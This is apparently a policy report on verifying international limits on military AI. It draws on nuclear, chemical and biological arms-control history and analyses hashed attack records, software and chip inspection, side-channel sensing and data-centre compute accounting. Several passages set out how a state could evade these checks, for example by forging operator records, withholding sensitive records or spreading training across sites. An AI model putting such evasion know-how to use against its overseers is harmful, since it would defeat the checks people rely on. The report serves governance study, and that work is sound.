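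Safeguards worked at the declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built undeclared facilities instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did so while under safeguards, and the inspectors did not notice. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned how far it had advanced only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

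The safeguards had this gap by design. According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and believed that most countries could not build everything a weapons programme needs and that no government would let inspectors look wherever they liked. After Iraq, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more sites, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country. They found traces of uranium at three suspected sites in Iran by wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles.

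The protocol is voluntary, and the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities. It also cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed when an opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Inspectors confirmed a violation, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran then began to abandon the limits.

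Washington and Moscow inspected each other directly, counting missiles, launchers, bombers and, later, the warheads on each missile. Their treaties provide the nearest precedent for continuous monitoring. Under the INF Treaty and START I, 30 monitors from each side lived beside the other's missile assembly plant. They never entered it, but they measured, and sometimes X-rayed, anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and revealed little. Its inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security.

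START I also allowed either side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A military AI agreement might well need a similar clause, and monitoring would then stop just when a government had the most reason to change its systems' instructions.

Governments now rarely agree to inspections of this kind. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Tefera and colleagues' category of verified agreements seems broad, because they place the SALT talks of the 1970s in the same tradition. Baker notes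 that the Soviet Union refused inspections under SALT I for fear of espionage, and the two sides relied on satellites.

### Chemical inspections and an unused right

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), count declared stockpiles and production plants, watch members destroy them, and make routine visits to look for banned chemicals. Any member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which can cover undeclared sites and begin within 12 hours of notification. Wasil and colleagues write that the accused state cannot refuse such an inspection.

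On paper this is the strongest right of access in any of the three regimes, but no member is publicly known to have used it. The likely reasons are political. An accuser may have to reveal where its suspicions came from, a search that finds nothing would embarrass it, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. The right may still deter cheating, as the possibility of a tax audit does, but only while governments believe that somebody would use it.

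Syria's use of chemical weapons, the best-known violation, did not depend on secrecy. Syria also failed to cooperate with OPCW inspections, and the other members suspended some of its rights. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Bashar al-Assad was gassing his own people and had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. Better detection would have changed little, because governments already knew about the attacks and did not agree on a response that stopped them.

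### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no system for counting weapons or inspecting sites. Members may share information voluntarily, consult one another, or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to visit the site. Defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

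Scharre and Lamberth still call the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". Most members have probably complied, but one exception was a superpower with the world's largest programme, so a count of compliant states understates the failure. Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added verification. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because visits might have exposed its companies' commercial secrets.

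Even with inspectors, the convention would have been hard to enforce, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Software can similarly be deleted and restored from a copy on ordinary computers, whereas uranium is harder to replace.

### Three inspections a year or seven

Governments that agree to inspections have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. The United States, which had once asked for 20, lowered its demand to seven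 in early 1963, but the two governments never agreed on a number.

Some arithmetic shows what was at stake. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred on Soviet territory each year and that inspectors chose among them at random. A single secret test would have had a 6 per cent chance of a visit under three inspections and a 14 per cent chance under seven. With five secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would have been

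1 − C(50 − k, 5) / C(50, 5)

where k is the number of inspections and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n. This comes to about 28 per cent for three inspections and 55 per cent for seven.

Intelligence would have improved on a random choice. But no formula can determine whether 28 or 55 per cent is enough, because that depends on how much a few undetected tests would matter, what a cheat would lose if caught, and how much spying the host fears. Soviet leaders saw inspectors as potential spies, while critics in the US Senate thought even seven visits were too few. In August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

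Better instruments have since made detection much easier. An international network of about 300 stations, built for the comprehensive test ban of 1996, picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. That treaty has still not taken effect because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Governments have also accepted far more uncertainty when they expected the other side to comply. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify the Moscow Treaty of 2002 by itself, but judged that Russia would probably reduce its arsenal anyway because keeping it was expensive. An AI agreement would require a similar judgment about how many forbidden instructions could go undetected before the agreement lost its value.

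### Fissile material, chips and instructions

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the comparison partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Whether a method of inspection would carry over to AI, however, depends on the physical properties of what it checks.

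| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | States with large, specialised plants | A few manufacturers | Anyone with access to the system |
| What an inspector can count | Kilograms | Individual chips, by serial number | Nothing with a fixed unit |
| Traces | Radiation and particles | No radiation | Only what somebody records |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Almost free |
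| Time to turn it to a forbidden use | Weeks or months | The time needed to load another program | Seconds |

Chips share the features of fissile material that matter most for accounting. They are physical and hard to make, and developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares tracking chips to the work of chemical inspectors, who track the ingredients of a weapon. Baker argues that, with preparation, checking chips would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. His claim covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on engineers finding affordable ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets. A count of data-centre chips would not include the small computer on the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

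Even chips differ from uranium in ways that make inspection less effective. Hatz notes that hidden chips are harder to find. Controlling chips also achieves much less once somebody has released the trained model. And a chip needs no conversion for military use, because the same chip can forecast the weather and rank targets.

Nuclear accounting does not work for instructions because it depends on the fact that matter cannot be copied. If a plant has received 100 kilograms of uranium and shipped 60, it should hold 40, and a shortfall is evidence that somebody removed some. An operator who copies a target description to another machine removes nothing, so the first machine's inventory still balances.

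The IAEA can space its visits by the time it takes to build a weapon, but no interval is also short enough for a setting that an operator can change and restore in seconds. Inspectors also have no equivalent of wiping surfaces for traces of uranium, because a deleted request leaves no trace unless another system recorded it and the operator could not alter that record.

Cold War negotiators sometimes avoided a similar problem by setting limits on things they could observe. Several treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because satellite images can show a missile but not what is inside it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all such drones, whatever software they run. Inspectors would then not need to read the software. But the ban would also cover drones that a person steers all the way to the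 target, and few armies that have watched the war in Ukraine would give those up.

Rules on how to use a weapon are a closer historical match for limits on instructions. Before both world wars, treaties required a submarine commander to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. These treaties effectively restricted the orders navies could give about a weapon they were free to keep. Germany tried at first to comply in the First World War, but surfacing to give a warning exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the rules collapsed in both wars. Survivors could at least report that a submarine had attacked without warning, whereas people on the ground after an air strike cannot tell whether an analyst or a program chose the target, or what anyone had asked the program to find.

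## Engineering proposals: records kept by weapons and inspection of their software

Some arms-control researchers want the weapon and its control station to store evidence of who or what chose each target. Others want inspectors to examine the weapon before anyone uses it. The stored records cover attacks that have already happened, while an inspection covers what the weapon could do, at least until someone changes its software.

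### Recording the operator's order

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, assume a treaty that would ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. They think it virtually impossible to verify that a permitted drone has no hidden option to attack on its own, and expect armed forces to reject such checks as far too intrusive. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains that the aim therefore changed to verifying that a person decided on each use of force, which may be possible even if nobody can verify the absence of autonomous weapons.

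The scheme would work as follows:

1. An operator at a control console selects a target and orders the attack. The console stores the video and other data on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands it receives. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, who might carry these codes in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
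2. The data from just before the selection of the target up to the order to attack becomes the main record. The state keeps it.
3. A device called a glass box, whose hardware and software are open to examination, stores a hash of the record together with the time of the order. This pair is the "use of force identifier".
4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also logs the moment of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
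5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the identifiers into the organisation's archive.
6. If evidence suggests that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes its hash and compares the result with the archived one.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the whole text of Genesis becomes 64 characters, and changing one letter would produce a completely different hash. The archive contains the hash of the attack record and a time. If the state later hands over a file whose hash differs from the archived one, somebody has altered the record. If the hashes match, the file is almost certainly the original, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The state can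 therefore keep its record secret without being able to change it unnoticed.

Once inspectors have copied a hash, they also know that the record existed by the day of their visit. They still depend on the clock in the glass box for the exact second of the order, as given in the time stamp.

Arms-control experts have considered such methods for decades. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that Richard Garwin proposed something similar in 1990 for declaring the locations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. An adversary could work out a short declaration by hashing every plausible version and seeing which one matches, so cryptographers add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Video of an attack varies too much for anyone to guess, but a one-line target description would need the random number.

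A matching record is good evidence that somebody with the right keys selected the target and ordered the attack at a particular console while a particular picture was on its screen. The time stamps show that the order came before the shot, and the weapon's identifier shows that it was in contact with that console. However, keys can pass from one person to another, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command.

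The record also covers only the operator's instructions. It would show an officer approving an attack on a lorry, and how many seconds she took, but not the filter that put the lorry on her list. Gubrud and Altmann would address this by requiring the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessed data. An officer who picked a target from Maven's yellow boxes would probably breach this rule, so the armed forces that use such software most would have the greatest difficulty accepting it.

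### What changed in 2024

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) kept the core of the scheme but revised how it would operate. In the 2013 version, the organisation could request a record only when it had enough evidence of a violation. Altmann now wants it to request records of some randomly chosen attacks too. He also suggests grounds for a challenge, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. The state would hand over the data once it no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much longer than a year.

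Inspectors would also need to travel less, because control stations could send their hashes to a national server and the organisation could download them over a secure channel.

The other main change concerns weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. A glass box on such a weapon would be lost, so the weapon would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would compute and store both hashes. This makes the scheme more relevant to current wars. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that both Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones, and that they need so many because they lose so many. But the revision removes the independent check that the second glass box provides on a reusable drone, because all the evidence from a single-use drone would pass through a station that the suspected state controls.

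Jamming can also leave gaps in the record. If an operator locks a drone onto a target and the link then fails, the station has a record of the order but not of the drone's last seconds. Investigators could learn which target the operator chose but not whether the drone hit it.

Altmann expects few technical or financial difficulties. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and a proposal in the US Senate would make targeting records mandatory. The scheme would add hashing software, glass boxes and a means of reading them, at a cost he calls negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. That comparison holds better for a large reusable drone than for a cheap disposable one. The scheme is still a concept, and he says it needs development and testing, beginning with simulations.

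### How many records to check

Suppose that 1 per cent of a state's attacks break the rule and that the organisation examines 300 records chosen at random. Each record has a 0.99 chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of attacks hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample of 300, so the same sample would do for 13,000 attacks or 130,000. The chance of finding a violation depends heavily on how common violations are, and it falls to 3 per cent if only one attack in 10,000 breaks the rule. Random checks can expose a regular practice but will usually miss an isolated breach, so the organisation would also need the right to ask about a particular attack.

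The calculation holds only if the records are complete. If half of the forbidden attacks left no record, violations would make up about 0.5 per cent of the records, and the chance of finding one would drop to 78 per cent. If none of them left a record, the chance would be zero however large the sample. A cheating state would try to keep those attacks out of the records. Inspectors would therefore need a separate count to compare with the archive, perhaps from the weapons' own boxes or from the witness reports and internet searches that Altmann recommends.

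A government that picked the 300 records itself could make sure that none of them showed violations. The organisation can prevent this by drawing the sample itself after it has archived the hashes, when the state can no longer alter anything. But a government could also use the delay in handing over data to hide violations. It might say that records from one front are still too sensitive to release, and if the violations happened there, a random sample of the other records would not reveal them.

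Finally, inspectors have to recognise violations. If they recognise only a share q of them, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01q)^300. If q is one in five, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the organisation would need about 1,500 records to raise it back to 95 per cent. Careful forgeries could bring q close to zero. Careless approvals pose a different problem, because two inspectors may watch the same officer look at a screen for fifteen seconds and disagree about whether she made a decision.

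Faulty records could also make lawful attacks look like violations. If 1 per cent of lawful attacks left a suspicious-looking record because of a faulty clock or a damaged file, a state that had never broken the rule would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent violation in a sample of 300 attacks.

### Inspecting command paths and chips

Inspectors have sometimes had to distinguish weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were identical from the outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts can measure the physical difference between their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no comparable test to detect a harmful outcome before it happens.

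Matthew Mittelsteadt's proposals in *AI Verification* avoid some of this difficulty because inspectors would check only whether AI could control one function, such as firing, rather than try to predict everything a weapon might do.

A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, targeting and firing. The state would open the subsystems that matter to the rule to inspectors, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones, and keep the others closed as quarantine zones. Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI and would trace where the firing subsystem gets its commands. The drone fails if a command to fire can come from a closed zone. It passes if such commands can come only from an open zone that contains no AI and leads back to a person. Engineers could separate the zones by leaving out the wire between them or by adding a checkpoint, a short program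 that accepts commands only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but not order it to fire.

This inspection shows which parts of the system can give the order to fire, but not what the drone searches for. A drone could pass even if its AI proposed every target, as long as a person pressed the button. The inspection also exposes the firing subsystem's code, which an enemy could study for ways to block or fake commands. Mittelsteadt accepts that more openness increases cyber risk, and that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way. An update after the inspection would undo the result if it added one closed zone to the checkpoint's list of approved sources.

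If a state will not let inspectors read its code, they could examine only the chips. Many AI systems run on processors designed for the large number of parallel calculations a model needs. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably does not control it. This inspection exposes little, assuming a visitor cannot learn a chip's design by looking at it.

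Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt is more cautious because an ordinary processor can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. This caution seems right, since Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. The presence of an AI chip is even weaker evidence that a drone is autonomous. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia carried small Nvidia computers, but a drone with only target lock might carry the same kind. A software update can turn one kind of drone into the other without changing the hardware, so inspecting the chips would not reveal the change.

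### Checking that the software has not changed

Mittelsteadt suggests two main ways to keep an inspection valid. In one, inspectors hash the code they have examined and check at later visits that the hash still matches. A device on the weapon could also compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it, which would make the monitoring continuous. The hash contains no readable code, but an adversary could learn from a series of changed hashes how often a force updates its weapons. A dishonest state might try to give the device a clean copy of the code while the weapon ran different code, so the device would have to read the memory the processor actually uses.

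A hash shows that something has changed but not what. A corrected spelling mistake and a new ability to choose targets would both produce a new hash, and either would require inspectors to return. They might have to return often. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures, and that the war in Ukraine has shown the importance of regular software updates. Representatives of Palantir and the drone maker Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that companies measure AI product timelines in weeks or months.

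If the hash covers only the program, a commander can change the target description without anyone noticing, but if it also covers mission settings, every new mission sets off an alert.

The other method relies on the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit as they run. A sensor on the weapon would first learn the patterns that the inspected software produces and then report any unfamiliar one. In *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017), researchers detected even minor malicious changes to a Siemens industrial controller's program by measuring its emissions. *AI Verification* cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that detected inserted malware more than 99 per cent of the time. Neither experiment involved a drone in flight, where power lines and radar jammers could distort the signal. Emissions also change as chips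 age, and a model may produce new patterns when it processes unfamiliar images.

Mittelsteadt considers the method attractive because the signal is too garbled to reveal a system's algorithms. Later work casts doubt on this. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image-recognition designs on a small Nvidia computer and recorded its radiation. A model trained on the recordings could easily tell the designs apart. The title of *BarraCUDA* (2023) claims that such processors also leak a model's weights, its internal numbers. An inspector's sensor might therefore collect the kind of information the method was supposed to keep secret.

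Inspectors cannot tell a network's task from its design. Two models could share a design, with one trained to search for ambulances and the other for tanks. When an update changes the patterns, inspectors must examine the software again and retrain the sensor.

### Forgery, wartime and secrecy

A hash can show that nobody has altered an attack record since the glass box registered it, but not that the record was true in the first place. A state could let a program choose targets, feed its orders into the console as if an operator had given them, and add footage of somebody's hands. Such footage is much easier to fabricate now than in 2013. The scheme makes forgery harder because the keys, the on-screen data, the two time stamps and the weapon's own data must all agree, and a forger would need them ready almost at the moment of the attack. This is a serious obstacle to faking one attack, but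 a state that had automated the process could repeat it with little extra effort. Altmann says that possible ways of cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

Evidence from outside the state's own archive could expose some forgeries. Kallenborn wants investigators to search downed drones for flight logs, images and identifiable components. If a drone cannot receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it acted alone, whatever the console record contains. An unusually fast reaction also suggests autonomy, as does a mass attack that adapts to events. The size of an attack is not enough, because a force can send hundreds of drones along pre-programmed routes without letting them choose targets. Military drones can be hard to examine because they may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators have fewer reference copies of their software than they have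 for commercial models.

A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya, and a senior Turkish defence official denied that anyone had used it that way. Both kinds of evidence would help in a dispute like this. An archived hash would have let an inquiry test the denial against a record made at the time.

Wartime is a harder problem, because a government could keep the rule for years and then switch its weapons to unaided attack on the first day of a war. Much of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concerns data centres, but monitoring them would not detect this switch, which requires no large computer. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the most effective autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. This reply is weaker than it was in 2013, because armed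 forces now openly test and use target lock, and a test of the forbidden version may look the same to an outside observer.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether devices attached to AI chips, though designed mainly for data centres, could let a state prove how its drones make decisions. The paper acknowledges that if the device only verifies, a state could stop the checks and break its commitment at any moment. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. Deterrence would then enforce the rule, and the device would provide warning. Attack records give a much later warning, because the organisation might not see them for a year. They could support a prosecution or sanctions but would not meet Nitze's test of detecting a violation in time to deny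 its benefit.

A force may also have a strong military reason to switch, as Ukraine does when Russian jamming cuts the links to its drones. The attack-record scheme uses the same links to prove human control, so jamming could deprive an honest Ukrainian unit of part of its proof. Drafters could reduce this conflict by counting the marking of the target as the order to attack, so a drone that later lost its link would still comply.

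States may refuse to share operational data. Gubrud replies that they would keep their own records and release them only in an orderly inquiry or perhaps a limited number of random checks. A thief who broke into the organisation's archive would find hashes, which are meaningless codes, but also the time stamps stored beside them. The times from each console would reveal how many attacks a unit made and when its crews were busiest, although a delay before download would make this information less valuable.

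Handing over a full record also reveals how well the sensors work and what the operator knew. The scheme in the 2013 paper lets a state disclose selected details, but a single hash can be checked only against the whole file. Engineers would have to hash the video, commands and identity codes separately so that a state could show that one part is unaltered and withhold the rest.

Altmann regards political will as the main problem. He suggests that before any treaty exists, states could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure. Even that may be optimistic, since *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research centre CIGI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in February 2026.

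### Testable conditions in purchase contracts

A state buying weapons can demand evidence from the seller without waiting for a treaty. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief that George Gor and Kofi Yeboah wrote for CIGI about AI-enabled weapons in Africa. It cites a count of 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. Buyers often cannot independently check a supplier's claims about how such a weapon identifies targets or when it withholds force.

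Gor and Yeboah propose that African states write common conditions into their contracts. Suppliers would declare every autonomous function and targeting limit, give buyers access to test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Assessors would check the weapon at delivery and after each update, and the buyer could suspend or end the contract if a supplier's claim failed a check. Few states can afford their own assessors, so regional bodies would share them and give them controlled access to sensitive systems. The African Commission on Nuclear Energy is a precedent for sharing the work. Common conditions would also give small buyers more bargaining power, especially where there are few suppliers.

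Goussac and Boulanin make a similar case for armed forces in general. They want requirements to be explicit and testable before a ministry invites bids, and to include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test procedures. They also warn that demanding an assurance does not verify it, so a ministry needs its own experts or a trusted outside evaluator.

A contract might state that a drone must never release a weapon without an authenticated command from its operator. Assessors could cut the link to the operator in a thousand varied trials and watch what the drone does. If it never fires, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent in conditions like those of the trials. They would not need to read any code, so the supplier's secrets would stay largely safe. An update would make the result out of date, but the contract obliges the supplier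 to report the change and submit to a new test.

Suppliers increasingly sell AI as a service with continuous updates, which makes it harder to define a new version. Goussac and Boulanin note that this practice undermines the usual assumption that a ministry buys a finished product and tests it once. A buyer could require a full set of trials for changes to targeting or firing and a shorter set for other changes, but it would then have to rely on the supplier to describe each change honestly or use a hash to detect unreported changes.

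Contract conditions also protect the buyer rather than the states a treaty would protect. They let the buyer check the seller, but a neighbouring state that fears the weapon learns nothing unless the buyer publishes the results. The buyer can waive a condition if war breaks out, and states that build their own weapons may have no outside supplier to bind by contract. A buyer has good reason to find out whether a drone will fire without orders, since its own troops may be nearby, but it has less reason to prevent itself from giving the drone an order that a treaty would forbid.

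## Engineering proposals: monitoring the computing sites that train and run military AI

Attack records and contract tests deal with finished weapons. Developers usually train the models for those weapons in data centres, and larger models, such as the ones that answer analysts' questions in Maven, also run there after training. Monitors at a data centre might therefore learn of a military model before it reached a weapon. The most detailed design for such monitoring is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with colleagues at RAND and elsewhere in 2025. It covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

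### What owners would declare

Anyone who owned or used a large group of chips would declare where the chips are and what work they have done. A declaration of work would contain the model's weights, the training data and code, and the requests that users sent. Owners would submit all this through equipment that lets a program check the files without letting the monitors read them. The monitors would then test four claims:

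- the chips did the declared work, and it produced the declared models and answers;
- that work complied with the rule;
- the known chips did no other large job;
- nobody has a large group of chips hidden elsewhere.

A state that wanted to cheat would lie about the claim that monitors are worst at testing. If monitors had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a lie about each of the first three claims and a 40 per cent chance for the last, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 40 per cent.

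The design tracks chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to follow. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Some rules would need only part of the scheme. To enforce a cap on the computing power a state may own, for example, monitors would need to know only that the owner has declared all its chips, not what the chips do.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

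Nuclear inspectors did well at declared plants but missed secret ones, and AI inspectors could face the same problem. Satellites can help find large data centres, but a state could build one underground or under the sea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so monitors could record new ones as they leave. For chips already in use, inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. These inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them.

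In a later version, the chips would prove their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip messages and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip that replied cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

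Researchers disagree about how small a site monitors can safely ignore. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets its threshold at thousands of chips under one owner, wherever they are, partly to spare smaller users from intrusion. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, twenty sites with 500 chips each could do the work of one site with 10,000, and monitors would have to cover them all. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion because a government breaking a treaty would have good reason to spread the work out, even though developers now prefer a few huge sites for convenience.

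### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups its methods into six layers. Each would test all four claims in a different way, so one layer might catch what another missed.

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, data and model behind each result | Current features probably not secure enough; many chips might need replacing |
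| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware, and the method of analysis is unfinished |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, heat and similar readings, together with re-running of sampled work | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
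| Interviews | Slips and inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Already in use for other agreements; effectiveness unclear |

The first layer depends on two features that some chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, to test a model confidentially. But the participants in that pilot were cooperating. A hostile government would try to defeat these protections, and similar ones have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with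 a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Flaws in hardware are also hard to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

Network taps don't rely on the monitored chips, but they produce far too much data to store in full. A tap on a connection between servers that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so monitors could store only random samples. Links between individual chips are even faster and often proprietary. Monitors would also need the traffic to be unencrypted, or the keys to decrypt it. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from random samples that a cluster ran only the declared job.

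The sensors in the third layer show how hard the chips worked, and the monitors compare this with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify a job when a state is trying to disguise it. They think identification might become feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like in the readings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no dates for any layer, but expects that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" now and only "limited" after those five years. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years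 of research, but they argue that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. The three reports share some authors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Scher helped write the Oxford survey, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that survey and the RAND report.

### Staff as a source of evidence

Until the technical layers work, monitors would depend heavily on people. Under the whistleblower scheme, the company or ministry would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the monitors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a supervisor could not tell who had reported something. Staff could compare their employer's declarations with what they know of their own work. An engineer might find that the declarations omit a project her team worked on for six months.

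A violation is harder to hide when many people know about the project. The published papers list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A team that adapts an existing model for targeting could be far smaller, and its members would have security clearances and might face prison for talking. AI systems that write code may shrink such teams further. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, whereas RAND researchers call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for military projects.

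Small teams also undermine the assumption that the layers of detection are independent. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and those chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. But a state that confined the work to a dozen loyal people might defeat all three at once, and the chance of detection could then fall to 50 per cent or lower.

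### Counting the work of a training run

Compute accounting is the attempt to match the work that chips could have done with the work their owner has declared. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that rate. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, and the site's output over that time is

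10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is enough to train a very large model. A training run of that size would be hard to hide at a monitored site, because it would keep every chip busy for a month. If the owner claimed the site was idle, an electricity meter would be enough to disprove it.

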